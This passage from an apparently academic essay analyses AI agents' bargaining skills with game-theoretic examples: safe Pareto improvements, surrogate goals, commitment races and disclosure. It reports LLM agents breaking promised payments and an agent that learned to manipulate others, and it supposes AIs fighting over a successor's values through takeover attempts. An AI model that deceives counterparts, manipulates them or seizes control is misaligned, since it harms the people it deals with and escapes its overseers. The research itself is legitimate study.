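They also trained one model to play both roles against itself. The two skills did not cancel out. Prices shifted in the seller's favour, the agents closed fewer deals, and total welfare fell by as much as 14 per cent of the surplus in the settings where one side knew more than the other. The damage from a shared skill came from a higher *q* here, rather than from a higher *L* as in the worked example. The experiment used one small model, trained with step-by-step reasoning switched off, so the size of the effect may not carry over to stronger systems.

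Who holds a skill can matter for reasons that payoffs do not capture. Dafoe and colleagues point out that many people approve of a parent using coercive power to keep a child from running into the road, or of a state keeping a monopoly on violence. The model treats the two parties as equals, so it cannot represent legitimate authority.

### How much is "mainly"?

Mukobi and colleagues ask that skilled play depend on cooperative capabilities "more than other kinds", which requires a common scale for comparing them. The model provides one by expressing the effects on conflict costs and of leverage as fractions of the value of a deal. The first is the change in the joint payoff. The second is the amount transferred from party 2 to party 1, which is half the change in *d*<sub>1</sub> − *d*<sub>2</sub>. When party 1's alternative improves from 0.2 to 0.4, the joint gain is 0.05 and the transfer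 is 0.10. On this scale, finding a better alternative mainly provides leverage, though it also lowers conflict costs.

People could reasonably choose different standards. A strict standard would require that party 2 not lose, so the transfer could be at most half the joint gain. Suppose a skill cuts *q* from 0.25 to 0.10 and raises its owner's disagreement payoff from 0.2 to 0.3. The joint payoff rises by 0.10 and the transfer is 0.05. The skill just meets the strict standard, because party 2's expected payoff stays at 0.425 while party 1 takes the whole gain. A looser standard would require only that the joint gain exceed the transfer, and someone who cares only about total welfare would ignore the transfer.

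Nash welfare, which Mukobi and colleagues use to score their agents, accounts for both effects by multiplying the parties' payoffs, measured from a reference point. They set that point at zero in their experiments. With the same reference point here, a better alternative for party 1 alone raises the product from about 0.18 to 0.19, so this measure would count the change as an improvement even though it leaves party 2 worse off.

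The verdict also depends on where agents use the skill. For each unit by which party 1 raises its own disagreement payoff, the joint payoff rises by *q*, the probability that talks fail, and leverage transfers one half. The transfer is therefore larger than the joint gain when talks fail less than half the time. When they fail more often than that, the joint gain is larger and the same skill passes the looser standard, although party 2 still loses unless failure is certain. This makes it hard to say that a skill mainly reduces conflict without also saying how often bargaining fails where agents will use it.

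### What the model leaves out

The model contains only two parties, so it would leave out the fishery downstream of the two factories. It also assumes the parties can divide the value of a deal as finely as they like, which removes a common source of conflict. If the hot-dog vendors cannot pay each other, for example, they can only take turns at the beach. Nash's rule gives each of them the beach half the time, for average earnings of $420 and $140. A rule that maximises the smaller of the two gains would give vendor 1 the beach a third of the time, for average earnings of $360 and $160. Each vendor can therefore cite a reasonable principle in favour of the rule that earns them more.

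Stastny, Riché and colleagues (2021) argue in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* that disagreement about fairness can cause cooperation to fail between AI systems that different developers trained separately. One developer may aim for the highest total payoff and another for the best result for the worse-off party. Both aims are reasonable, but agents that pursue them rigidly may never settle on the same agreement. The ability to adapt to another party's standard of fairness could reduce conflict, but the bargaining model cannot show this because both parties in it apply the same rule.

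Real agents may not turn better alternatives into better deals, either. In *LLM Rationalis?*, Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) had small OpenAI models negotiate the sale of a house. The seller would accept as little as $225,000, and the buyer would pay up to $235,000. They varied the strength of each side's alternatives and the time pressure each side faced. When agents based on GPT-4.1-nano had details about the house, they reached a median price of $235,000 whether the seller's position was strong or weak. These were weak models even then, and more capable ones may well use their alternatives better.

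In the grocery experiments, the side that knew both parties' limits tended to concede towards the ambitious offers of an opponent that didn't. Bargaining theory predicts that when only one side knows both limits, it will take most of the surplus. Miceli-Barone and colleagues found the opposite with all five models they tested before any training. An agent's leverage therefore can't be inferred directly from its formal bargaining position.

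The model's most serious omission is that it holds *q* fixed. In practice, how often talks fail depends on how hard the parties push. In a simple model by Rasmusen, each party chooses how tough to be. Its share of the pie is its own toughness divided by the total, and the probability of breakdown is the total divided by 12. Both parties choose a toughness of 3, so they split the pie equally if they reach a deal, but talks fail half the time. If both were less tough by the same amount, they would get the same shares and talks would fail less often. Neither backs down alone, because it would get a smaller share.

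Bargaining breaks down less often in Rasmusen's model if the risk of breakdown rises more steeply as the parties get tougher. In one version, the probability of breakdown falls to about 17 per cent. The shares remain equal because a party with more than half would have more to lose from breakdown, and so less reason to be tough.

In that model, both parties get nothing if bargaining fails. If they had less to lose, they might demand more, so a change that lowers *L* could raise *q*. In the worked example, raising both disagreement payoffs from 0.2 to 0.3 improves the joint payoff only if *q* stays below 37.5 per cent. Conversely, fear of a larger loss could make the parties more careful and lower *q*. If each party can reduce the other's disagreement payoff to zero, the joint payoff stays at its starting level if this caution lowers *q* from 25 to 15 per cent.

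## Lowering conflict costs while keeping demands unchanged

A safe Pareto improvement (SPI) could keep agents from demanding more when they have less to lose from conflict. The agents arrange for failed bargaining to do less damage, but commit to bargain as if it would do as much damage as before. If they keep this commitment, conflict does less damage and no agent gains leverage. This makes SPIs the clearest candidate for a differentially beneficial capability.

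The idea began as a way to deflect threats. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed the first version in 2016, in unpublished work at the Center. Tobias Baumann coined the term "surrogate goals" in a 2017 blog post, *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, which describes the added goal as a honeypot for threats. SPIs are a later, more general version.

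### A change that works whatever the original strategies

In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2022) imagine two countries that both want an oil-rich desert. Each parliament leaves the decision to a commission of experts, and neither parliament knows how likely the commissions are to end up at war. The parliaments can still improve the outcome by telling the commissions to send only their leaders, without an army, and to treat a clash between the leaders as if it were as bad as a war. The commissions then face the same strategic problem as before, so they should make the same choices. If both would have invaded, two unarmed leaders now make rival claims instead of two armies fighting. Each country's instructions apply only if the other country gives the same ones, because otherwise an army could invade an undefended neighbour.

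The argument assumes that the delegates never pick an option when another would be better whatever the opponent does. It also assumes that they play two games the same way if the games differ only in the names of the options and the scale of the payoffs. Both assumptions look mild, though the second requires the delegates to take a pretend war as seriously as a real one.

DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, define an SPI more generally, as a transformation of strategies. Let *p* = (*p*<sub>1</sub>, *p*<sub>2</sub>) be the strategies two parties would otherwise use, and let *f* replace them with *f*<sub>1</sub>(*p*<sub>1</sub>) and *f*<sub>2</sub>(*p*<sub>2</sub>). Then *f* is an SPI if, for every possible *p* and each party *i*,

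*U*<sub>i</sub>(*f*(*p*)) ≥ *U*<sub>i</sub>(*p*)

and if at least one party does strictly better for some *p*. An agreement to split everything equally would fail this test, because a party whose original strategy would have won it 60 per cent would lose by the change. For the same reason, the parties to an SPI don't have to agree on what a fair split would be.

The definition of an SPI doesn't mention demands, so DiGiovanni adds a separate property called demand preservation, which requires each party to demand the same after the SPI is applied to its strategy as before. The term and its formal version are both provisional, because what counts as a "demand" is clear in simple cases but not in general.

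The bargaining model from the previous section shows why it matters that demands stay unchanged. When party 1 removed party 2's alternative, party 2's disagreement payoff fell from 0.2 to 0 and party 1's share of a deal rose to 0.6. Suppose party 2 finds a way to keep its 0.2 if talks fail, but has its agent keep bargaining as if it would get nothing. Party 1's share stays at 0.6 and its expected payoff at 0.50, while party 2's expected payoff rises from 0.30 to 0.35. If party 2's agent bargained on the true figure instead, party 1's expected payoff would fall back to 0.425, and party 1 would have good reason to resist the arrangement.

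### A threat to burn money

A surrogate goal is an added goal that draws threats away from what the agent's principal cares about. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché et al., 2026) gives an example before testing the idea on language models. Alice threatens to spend $100 on adverts attacking Bob's business unless Bob leaves the local market. An AI agent makes such decisions for Bob, and he tells it to treat Alice burning $100 as exactly as bad as her spending $100 on the adverts. Alice can now threaten to burn the money instead.

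Suppose the adverts would cost Bob $300 in lost business. Leaving the market would cost Bob $200 and bring Alice $200. Bob's agent gives in 70 per cent of the time, and Alice carries out her threat whenever it refuses.

| | Threat to run adverts | Threat to burn money |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that Bob's agent gives in | 70% | 70% |
| Cost to Alice of carrying out the threat | $100 | $100 |
| Harm to Bob if she does | $300 | $0 |
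| Alice's expected gain | $110 | $110 |
| Bob's expected loss | $230 | $140 |
| Expected conflict cost | $120 | $30 |

Alice is exactly as well off as before, and Bob saves $90. The surrogate goal doesn't reduce the remaining $140, which Bob can expect to lose by giving in. Committing the agent never to give in might protect Bob better, but it would hurt Alice, giving her a reason to fight the commitment or pretend not to have noticed it. Oesterheld and colleagues point out another advantage of surrogate goals, which is that Bob doesn't need to work out how strong Alice's position is. He would need to know that to choose the right fixed sum to offer her to go away.

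With these numbers Alice has no reason to prefer the harmless threat, so she might still threaten adverts. Bob could make the agent a little less likely to give in to threats about adverts. But if Alice failed to understand the surrogate goal and threatened adverts anyway, the agent would refuse more often than before, and more of her threats would end in real harm. Bob could instead make the harmless threat slightly cheaper for her. DiGiovanni describes a policy under which the agent is as likely to give in to a surrogate threat as to an ordinary threat that would cost the threatener α times as much to carry out. With α at about 1.02, Bob's agent responds to a threat to burn $98 as it would to a threat to spend $100 on adverts. Alice gains 60 cents on average by switching, and her incentive to demand more hardly changes.

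A large discount would shift leverage. *Surrogate goals and private information* (2019) analyses this with the Nash bargaining solution. Suppose the target would pay a ransom *R* to avoid a fully credible threat that would cost it *T* and cost the threatener *C*. Compared with execution of the threat, the target gains *T* − *R* and the threatener gains *C* + *R*. The product of the two gains is largest at

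*R* = (*T* − *C*)/2

If *T* is $300 and *C* is $100, the ransom is $100. If the surrogate threat costs only $60 to carry out, and the agent minds it just as much, the ransom rises to $120. The costs of the two threats therefore have to match closely to keep the ransom the same, which is difficult in practice. Baumann notes in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* that usually at least one side does not know exactly how attractive each threat is to the threatener.

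Alice must also believe that Bob's agent really minds money being burned. If she suspects that it would ignore the surrogate threat, she will go back to the adverts. A higher α can make up for some of that doubt, but it somewhat weakens Bob's bargaining position.

### Renegotiation and simulated conflict

Agents can also keep their goals and change only what happens after they fail to agree. DiGiovanni and colleagues study this with programs that can read each other's code. A renegotiation program follows its original strategy unless its counterpart is also a renegotiation program. In that case, it works out what outcome the two original strategies would produce. If that outcome would be bad for both, it proposes one that is better for both, and carries out the proposal if the counterpart has made the same one.

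DiGiovanni gives an example in which agents A and B negotiate over the values of a successor AI, and each will try to seize control if they can't agree. A demands 50 per cent of the influence over those values, no matter what. B demands 80 per cent and will set off a doomsday device if A refuses. The demands add up to 130 per cent, so B sets off the device. With renegotiation, A and B make the same demands and still fail to agree. But both have proposed the same fallback, an attempted takeover without doomsday devices, so they fight over control and the world survives.

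Suppose the device would destroy everything, while a struggle for control would destroy 40 per cent of the value and give each side an even chance of winning the rest. If failed talks lead to the struggle instead of the device, each agent's expected payoff from conflict rises from 0 to 0.3 and the conflict cost falls from 1 to 0.4, but talks fail as often as before.

B also keeps whatever leverage the device gave it. If A's original strategy was to yield to such threats, A would still have to yield.

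Simulated conflict is a kind of renegotiation in which the fallback copies the original conflict without the destruction. The fallback can be a simulated war or, as DiGiovanni and colleagues suggest, a lottery with the same odds, like the draw Powell considered. DiGiovanni mentions two rough precedents. One is single combat, and the other is counting coup, a custom of the North American Plains in which warriors won honour by touching an enemy.

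Keeping demands unchanged would be hard, as Fearon's example of a dispute over $100 illustrates. War costs each side $20 and is worth $30 to each, so a simulated war with the same odds would be worth $50. To keep its demands unchanged, a side that would have accepted $35 to avoid the real war must still accept $35, although it could now refuse and expect $50. An ordinary bargainer would refuse, so the agent's commitment to bargain as before has to hold even when breaking it would benefit the agent.

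### A token game on Chicken

Surrogate goals also require the other side to know what an agent really wants, which means seeing into its decision-making. That may be impossible if people with a stake in the outcome make the decisions in their heads. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, look for SPIs that need only promises an observer can check afterwards, since courts can enforce these and breaking them damages a reputation. One of their methods is the token game. The parties first sign a binding agreement on what they will do after each possible combination of moves. Each then privately writes down a move, and they reveal their moves together. The moves have no effect except through the agreement.

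*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) extends the method by letting the parties pay each other. Its example is a version of Chicken in which player 2 has a third option, Concede, which gives player 1 a payoff of 8 and player 2 nothing. The token game makes use of this outcome, which has the highest total payoff but which the players would never reach on their own because player 2 always does better by swerving.

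| Moves | Original payoffs (player 1, player 2) | Token payoffs | What the players then do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 | Draw lots: both dare with probability 5/12, otherwise both swerve |
| 1 dares, 2 swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 | 1 dares, 2 concedes, and 1 pays 2 three units |
| 1 swerves, 2 dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 | 1 dares, 2 concedes, and 1 pays 2 five units |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 | 1 dares, 2 concedes, and 1 pays 2 four units |

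The token game changes every original payoff *v* to 0.5*v* + 2.5. Multiplying all of a player's payoffs by a positive number and adding a constant does not change which gambles that player prefers, so the players have no new reason to dare or to swerve. Both games have an equilibrium in which each player dares one time in six, but each player's expected payoff in that equilibrium rises from about 2.7 to about 3.8 in the token game.

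Both players can accept the token game, since each expects to win it and would lose nothing by playing it. They might reject the seemingly simpler option, in which player 2 concedes and they share the 8 units equally. Each may expect to win the original game too and get 5, or may at least say so, and no fixed agreement can give both of them 5, because that would take 10 units.

"Leverage unchanged" has a limited meaning here. When one player dares and the other swerves, their payoffs are 5 and 1 in the original game, and 5 and 3 in the token game. The same player comes out ahead for the same reasons, but by less, and the player who swerves receives the whole gain. An SPI guarantees that the change leaves nobody worse off, but not that players gain equally or that the gap between their payoffs stays the same.

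Token games with payments depend on value that the players would otherwise leave unused. Without the Concede option, every outcome of this game except the crash has a total of 6, so payments alone can't produce an SPI. Sauerberg and Oesterheld suggest bringing in an outsider. The players sell a security that pays 24 if both dare in the token game. If that happens, they choose an outcome with a total of 6 instead of crashing and hand over 24 units, which leaves each of them at −9. Daring is therefore as dangerous for them as before, but the 24 units go to the holder of the security instead of being destroyed. If each player dares one time in six, the security is worth 24/36, or two-thirds of a unit, and selling it at that price raises the players' expected total from 5⅓ to the maximum of 6. The buyer must have no influence over how the players act, and the players must make no other commitments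 before the sale, because they could raise the price by making a crash more likely.

### Demands that anticipate the SPI

So far the original strategies have been held fixed, but agents that expect an SPI may raise their demands in advance. DiGiovanni compares this with moral hazard, the tendency of insured people to take more risks.

Suppose one agent can demand either 50 or 60 per cent of a resource. Its counterpart rejects the first demand 10 per cent of the time and the second 30 per cent of the time. If talks fail, both get nothing, unless they have agreed on a fallback that gives each 30 per cent of the resource.

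| Fallback | Demand | Agent's expected payoff | Counterpart's expected payoff | Joint payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | 50% | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.90 |
| No | 60% | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.70 |
| Yes | 50% | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.96 |
| Yes | 60% | 0.51 | 0.37 | 0.88 |

The fallback improves both parties' payoffs for either demand, so it is an SPI. But it also raises the agent's best demand from 50 to 60 per cent, which lowers the counterpart's payoff from 0.45 to 0.37. The joint payoff falls too, from 0.90 to 0.88, because the extra failures outweigh the reduction in damage from each one.

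DiGiovanni proposes two conditions that might rule this out. Participation independence requires an agent to make the same demands as it would if its counterpart had not taken part in the SPI. Foreknowledge independence requires an agent to make the same demands as it would if it had known, before choosing them, that its counterpart would not take part. Suppose an agent demands 60 per cent whether or not its counterpart takes part, but would have demanded only 50 per cent if it had known in advance that the counterpart would not. This agent meets the first condition but violates the second.

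The agent in the table behaves like this if it counts on the fallback when it chooses its demand and then sticks to that demand. Its counterpart faces a demand for 60 per cent whether or not it joins, so it should join and get 0.37 rather than 0.28. Participation independence gives the counterpart this reason to take part, but doesn't protect it from the loss from 0.45 to 0.37, which happened when the agent first took the fallback into account. A counterpart that can't use SPIs at all does even worse, because it faces a higher demand and a 30 per cent chance of failure with no fallback.

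DiGiovanni leaves open whether agents will insist on foreknowledge independence, and considers the precise argument for it less clear than the argument for participation independence. But this stronger condition seems to be the relevant one for someone who wants to advance SPIs because they leave leverage unchanged. Participation independence compares two situations in which the agent already expects the SPI, while the claim about leverage concerns the effect of introducing the SPI.

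Adopting a surrogate goal before setting demands may help, because the agent then already cares about the threats its demands might provoke and has a reason to be careful. A principal who sets the demands first, knowing that later threats will be harmless, lacks this reason. Adopting the goal first may still not be enough, since people make many relevant choices long before an AI agent negotiates anything. DiGiovanni cites a remark by Oesterheld that it would be a problem to spend years making different decisions, such as how to train one's AI systems, because one knew that a surrogate goal would eventually limit the damage. A counterpart would find it hard to detect whether this expectation had influenced earlier decisions.

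### Reasons to join, and the choice between SPIs

Even a party that would gain from an SPI may worry that its willingness to join will make others bargain harder. DiGiovanni and colleagues show that, in their setting, a party can always replace its original program with some renegotiation program without lowering its expected payoff, as long as it is certain that others won't punish it for doing so. This assumption is reasonable if counterparts look closely at what the party's program would do, since a renegotiation program responds to anyone who refuses to renegotiate exactly as the original would. It is less reasonable if counterparts rely on rough categories and treat everyone who uses SPIs as an easier target. The results also assume that the parties choose their programs independently and can read each other's programs exactly.

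The parties must also settle on the same SPI. For example, two assistants might be choosing among three meeting slots for their principals. The first slot is worth 3 to one principal and 1 to the other, the second is worth 1 and 3 respectively, and the third is worth 1 to each. If each assistant insists on its principal's favourite, there is no meeting and both principals get 0. The third slot is an obvious fallback, but each assistant could also insist that the fallback be its principal's favourite, and if both do, the same conflict recurs. Oesterheld and Conitzer call this the SPI selection problem.

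DiGiovanni and colleagues offer a partial solution, in which each party should be willing to accept any fallback that gives the other no more than conceding completely would have. In the scheduling example, the third slot qualifies because it gives each principal 1, the same as conceding, so neither assistant has a reason to hold out for it. This guarantees each principal at least 1, though both of the better slots have a higher total. DiGiovanni acknowledges that the published algorithm makes the offer unconditionally, which lets a counterpart renegotiate aggressively at little risk. Making the offer depend on the counterpart's restraint would probably fix this, but the proof still needs checking.

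Oesterheld has also identified what he calls a gap in the theoretical justification for SPIs. In the original framework, an SPI is better for everyone than telling the delegates to play the real game, but that doesn't show it is better than every other instruction. For instance, Bob might prefer to make the agent stubborn so that Alice gives up, rather than give it its ordinary goals or the surrogate goal. One response is to look for transformations that improve on any strategy the parties might have chosen, including stubborn ones, as DiGiovanni and colleagues try to do.

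A capability that lowers conflict costs without changing leverage is therefore possible in theory, at least between agents that can make conditional commitments and verify each other's commitments. The agent must be able to arrange a harmless fallback, set its demands without counting on that fallback, and give its counterpart good reason to believe that it has done so. An agent that can only arrange the fallback would be the one in the table that asks for 60 per cent.

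## Sorting particular bargaining skills

An SPI requires an agent to commit itself, prove that it has done so and predict how its counterpart will respond. Agents can also use these skills separately, with very different effects. A skill may change the chance that talks break down, the loss if they do, and the division of the gains if they succeed. For almost every skill, there is some setting in which the usual judgment of whether it is beneficial or harmful is wrong.

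### Finding deals that are better for both

Finding deals that benefit both sides is probably the safest bargaining skill. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two people who trade fruit. If one prefers apples and the other oranges, a swap leaves both better off.

In the bargaining model with disagreement payoffs of 0.2 and a breakdown risk of 0.25, suppose that finding a better package raises the value of a deal from 1 to 1.2. Each party's expected payoff rises from 0.425 to 0.5, and the shares stay equal. The expected conflict cost also rises, from 0.15 to 0.20, because the parties have more to lose if they fail to agree. This skill would therefore look harmful if judged by conflict costs alone. The broad definition that Hammond and colleagues use avoids this problem because settling for a poorer package when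 a better one was available is itself a Pareto-inefficient outcome.

Skill at finding valuable packages gives an agent leverage when its counterpart lacks it. If several packages are worth a combined 1.2 to the two sides, the agent that finds them can propose the one that gives its counterpart 0.5 and keep 0.7 for itself. Both sides also have a reason to hide how much they want a trade. Wyse and colleagues point out that someone who would give ten oranges for an apple may pretend to care less to give up only five. If the other person won't accept fewer than six, the pretence prevents a trade that would have been good for both.

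### Modelling the other side

Theory of mind is the ability to work out what others believe, want and feel. It usually makes negotiations less likely to break down, because an agent that knows what its counterpart would accept can avoid offers that would be rejected. Its effect on how the gains are divided depends on what the agent would have done without that knowledge.

Suppose the bicycle seller, who has another offer of $100, makes each buyer a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. Half the buyers would pay up to $160 and the other half only $110. If the seller can't tell them apart, the best price is $160. Half the buyers accept, and the seller gains $30 on average, compared with $10 at a price of $110. If the seller's agent can tell the buyers apart, it charges each buyer their limit. Every sale goes through, and the seller's average gain rises to $35. No buyer is worse off, because none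 of them gained anything when the price was $160.

Suppose instead that the second group would pay up to $140. If the seller can't tell the buyers apart, the best price is $140, which everyone accepts, and the keener buyers pay $20 less than their limit. An agent that can recognise the keener buyers will charge them $160. This takes $20 from each of them and prevents no breakdowns, since they would all have bought at $140 anyway. The agent's skill is the same in both markets, and only the buyers' limits differ.

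Deeper understanding can even make cooperation harder. Dafoe and colleagues give the example of a Prisoner's Dilemma that lasts a known number of rounds. Defecting is best in the last round, because the other player has no chance to respond. If both players know this, they have no reason to cooperate in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round. Each step back requires another layer of knowledge about what the other player knows. Cooperation can therefore survive if the players' mutual knowledge has fewer layers than the game has rounds.

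### Disclosure and verification

Verified disclosure addresses private information, which Fearon identified as a cause of war. If the bicycle seller can prove that another buyer has offered $120, the buyer won't mistake that offer for a bluff and walk away from a price of $140. This makes breakdown less likely but doesn't reduce the loss if it happens.

The ability to prove an offer also affects the price. A seller with a real offer gains by showing it, but a seller without one may do worse than before, because buyers who know that sellers can prove their offers will take silence as a sign that the seller has none.

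Disclosure is riskier when only one side discloses. A buyer who reveals a limit of $160 to a seller who reveals nothing has given the seller the knowledge that was worth $20 in the second market. Technical restrictions on how others use the information can reduce this risk. Dafoe and colleagues describe structured transparency, which uses cryptography to let the owner of information permit one narrow use of it and otherwise keep it private. Two agents might let a program check their limits and report only whether a deal is possible, provided the program can verify what they enter. Hammond and colleagues add that an AI system could credibly commit to erasing private information, whereas people cannot forget at will.

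Disclosing private information only on certain conditions can also help. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) cites theoretical work in which agents sustain efficient outcomes this way.

### Cheap talk and deception

Cheap talk works best between agents that want nearly the same thing. Two drivers who tell each other which way they will turn can avoid a crash, and neither gains by lying. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) explains that non-binding promises to cooperate achieve nothing in a Prisoner's Dilemma.

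Most bargaining lies between these extremes. Wyse and colleagues tested non-binding promises in a board game for two language-model agents. To reach a goal, each player had to cross coloured squares, paying a chip of the matching colour for each. One player held mostly red chips and the other mostly blue, so they could promise to pay for some of each other's moves. Across six models, the agents failed to make 32 per cent of the promised payments on average, either by choice or because they had run out of chips. The figure was 1 per cent for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 94 per cent for Qwen-3-30B, a small open model.

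Dafoe and colleagues suggest that cheap talk favours cooperation because the listener can ignore it. This freedom limits the harm, but it leaves the speaker considerable leverage. Suppose that, in the bargaining model, messages cut the chance of breakdown from 0.25 to 0.10, raising the joint payoff from 0.85 to 0.94. The listener expects 0.425 without the channel, so it has reason to keep listening as long as it gets at least that much. A skilled speaker could therefore take up to 0.515, which includes the whole 0.09 gain from communication.

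A deceiver can also send accurate messages while the stakes are small, then lie once when they are large, so that the listener stops listening too late to avoid the harm. Hammond and colleagues cite an experiment in which an agent with partly conflicting interests learned to manipulate others through a shared communication channel. Some messages also do harm as soon as they are read. Refusing to answer a blackmailer, for example, does not remove the threat. Dafoe and colleagues' suggestion therefore seems right for repeated, low-stakes exchanges but doubtful for a single important negotiation.

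Deception mostly provides leverage, but it often also makes breakdown more likely. If the bicycle seller invents a rival offer of $120 and the buyer believes it, Nash's price rises from $130 to $140. If the buyer responds by inventing an alternative at $140, the price returns to $130. But if the seller claims to have an offer of $140 and the buyer claims to have an alternative at $120, no price seems acceptable to both, and they lose a sale that would have gained them a combined $60.

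A lie can also prevent coercion. In Clifton's threat game, a target that convinces the threatener it cannot pay removes the reason for the threat. Few people would object to lying in this case, but an agent that can fool an extortionist can probably fool an honest buyer too.

### Four kinds of commitment

Dafoe and colleagues distinguish commitments in two ways, which together give four kinds. An agent can make a unilateral commitment alone, while a multilateral commitment takes effect only if several agents consent. An unconditional commitment binds an agent whatever happens, while a conditional one depends on what others do or on some event.

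Unilateral unconditional commitments are the easiest to make, since an agent only has to take a step that is hard to reverse. For example, a large firm that commits to a technical standard can lead smaller firms to adopt it, to everyone's benefit. But others can exploit such commitments. Hammond and colleagues mention Red Lobster's "Endless Shrimp" offer, which some have blamed for the restaurant chain's bankruptcy.

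Conditional commitments are harder to make alone because the agent has to bind itself to a more complicated pattern of behaviour. Most conditional commitments in use may be multilateral, like legal contracts. The line between unilateral and multilateral commitments is not always sharp. Dafoe and colleagues give the example of the National Popular Vote Interstate Compact, in which each participating US state promises to give its electoral votes to the winner of the national popular vote if enough other states promise the same. Each state passes its own law, but together the promises work like a single agreement.

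In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a conditional commitment can secure cooperation that an unconditional one cannot. In the version that Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use in *CoopEval*, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Suppose player 1 commits unconditionally to cooperating. Player 2 can then get 2 by cooperating or 3 by defecting, so it defects. If player 1 instead commits to cooperate if and only if player 2 does, player 2 chooses between 2 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection, so it cooperates. Both players then get 1 more than they would from mutual defection. This works only if player 2 believes the commitment and player 1 can make its move depend on player 2's.

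With slightly different terms, the same device gives one player leverage over the other. Suppose player 1 commits to cooperate 55 per cent of the time if player 2 always cooperates, and to always defect if player 2 does not. Player 2 gets an average of 1.10 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so it still cooperates. Player 1 averages 2.45. Both are better off than under mutual defection, but player 1 takes nearly all the gain, and their total of 3.55 is less than the 4 they would get from full cooperation.

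Even an honest promise can support extortion. Ransomware is malicious software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Hammond and colleagues note that it becomes more effective if the attacker can commit to restoring the files. Suppose the files are worth $10,000 to the victim and the ransom is $4,000. If attackers restore files only 30 per cent of the time, paying recovers $3,000 worth of files on average, so the victim refuses. If attackers can bind themselves to restore the files, the victim pays. Once an attack has happened, this promise leaves both sides better off, but it also makes attacks profitable, so there will be more of them.

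### Two demands for 60 per cent

Agents that can each commit to a demand can end up in a conflict neither wanted. DiGiovanni describes two AIs competing for a resource. Each can lock a successor agent into demanding 60 per cent of it, but needs time to verify whether the other has done the same. Both may therefore lock in their demands before either learns that they add up to 120 per cent.

A made-up example shows why each AI might risk locking in its demand. Suppose the resource is worth 100 and two flexible AIs would split it equally. If only one locks in its demand, it gets 60 and the other settles for 40. If both do, they fight and end up with 20 each.

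| One AI's choice | Its payoff if the other stays flexible | Its payoff if the other locks in |
|---|---|---|
| Stay flexible | 50 | 40 |
| Lock in 60 | 60 | 20 |

An AI benefits from locking in only if the other AI stays flexible, as in the game of Chicken. In the equilibrium where both use the same strategy, each locks in one time in three, so they fight one time in nine. Each has an expected payoff of about 46.7. Neither gains leverage on average, and both do worse than if neither could lock in.

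The AIs might avoid this problem if each committed to demand 60 unless it found that the other had made an incompatible commitment. But DiGiovanni explains that an AI known to back down invites high demands. With the payoffs above, its counterpart could lock in every time and collect 60. An AI may therefore prefer to keep its commitment unconditional.

A firmer policy is to accept a demand for 60 only three-quarters of the time. The AI making the demand would then average 0.75 × 60 + 0.25 × 20 = 50, the same as from an equal split, so it would have no reason to ask for more. This discourages opportunists without making conflict certain. It works less well against an AI that sincerely believes it deserves 60, because if that AI keeps making the demand, a quarter of the negotiations will end in conflict.

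### Commitment races

An AI that commits first gets 60, so each has a reason to hurry. In *The "Commitment Races" problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) argues that agents that choose actions purely by their expected consequences want to commit as soon as possible, and that committing too soon can be disastrous. Committing first mainly means committing before learning of the other agent's commitments. This is an advantage because an agent that already knows of those commitments does best by adapting to them.

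In one of Kokotajlo's examples, two AIs modify themselves to resist and punish anyone who bullies them. They use different formulas for a fair bargain, so each regards some of the other's reasonable requests as bullying. When they meet years later, their commitments lead to all-out war. Both commitments were defensive, but each AI made its own without knowing enough about the other.

Kokotajlo offers the argument tentatively and does not claim that such disasters are the default. One objection is that a sensible agent would not give in to commitments that others made only to exploit it. If enough agents refused, committing early would no longer be worthwhile. That seems right for agents that reason well, but an AI might make its most important commitments early in its development, before it can reason that well.

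When more than two agents are involved, one agent's commitment can also protect another. *Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?* (2023) describes a game in which one agent uses a threat to control what a second does. A third agent can neutralise the threat by committing before the other two, but not by committing last.

Commitments that deter conflict can also make it more destructive. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union developed Perimeter, an automated system often called "Dead Hand", to guarantee a nuclear launch even if an attack had incapacitated its leaders. Hammond and colleagues point out that such a system leaves little chance of stopping a launch once it is triggered. In the bargaining model, it lowers *q* and raises *L*. AI agents could make this trade-off more common, because some threats are credible only if no human can intervene, which is a reason to delegate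 them to machines.

### What others can see, and when

Transparency can curb a commitment race or feed it. The difference depends largely on whether agents can see a commitment before it becomes binding.

In the 60 per cent example, a commitment that stays secret is useless because the other AI doesn't know about it and demands the usual half. The demands clash and both get 20. If the other AI can verify the commitment as soon as it is binding, it will settle for 40. The two no longer clash by accident, but the faster one gets the larger share, so both have a reason to invest in speed. If verification is delayed, they have the same reason to invest in speed and can also clash.

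If each AI can watch the other preparing to commit, it can object before the commitment is made. The Effective Altruism Foundation's agenda suggests learning from the Treaty on Open Skies, under which member states let each other fly over their territory to monitor military activities. A compulsory waiting period might let AI agents monitor each other in a similar way. Each would announce its commitment but could withdraw it before the period ended, after seeing what the others had announced. Agents might then each try to decide last, so the rules for ending the period would need careful design.

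An AI system that can simulate another agent can also learn what that agent would do in situations that have not yet arisen. According to *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, theoretical work has found that simulation can lead to cooperation if distrust is the only obstacle, but it can also lower welfare by enabling new threats. For example, a threatener might simulate several possible targets and pick one that would give in.

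### Punishing defectors

The ability to punish makes agents less likely to break an agreement, but it increases the damage when they do. The Cooperative AI Foundation's course describes it as a dual-use capability that is easy to overlook. Social norms cannot function unless someone can punish violators, but the same ability is useful for extortion.

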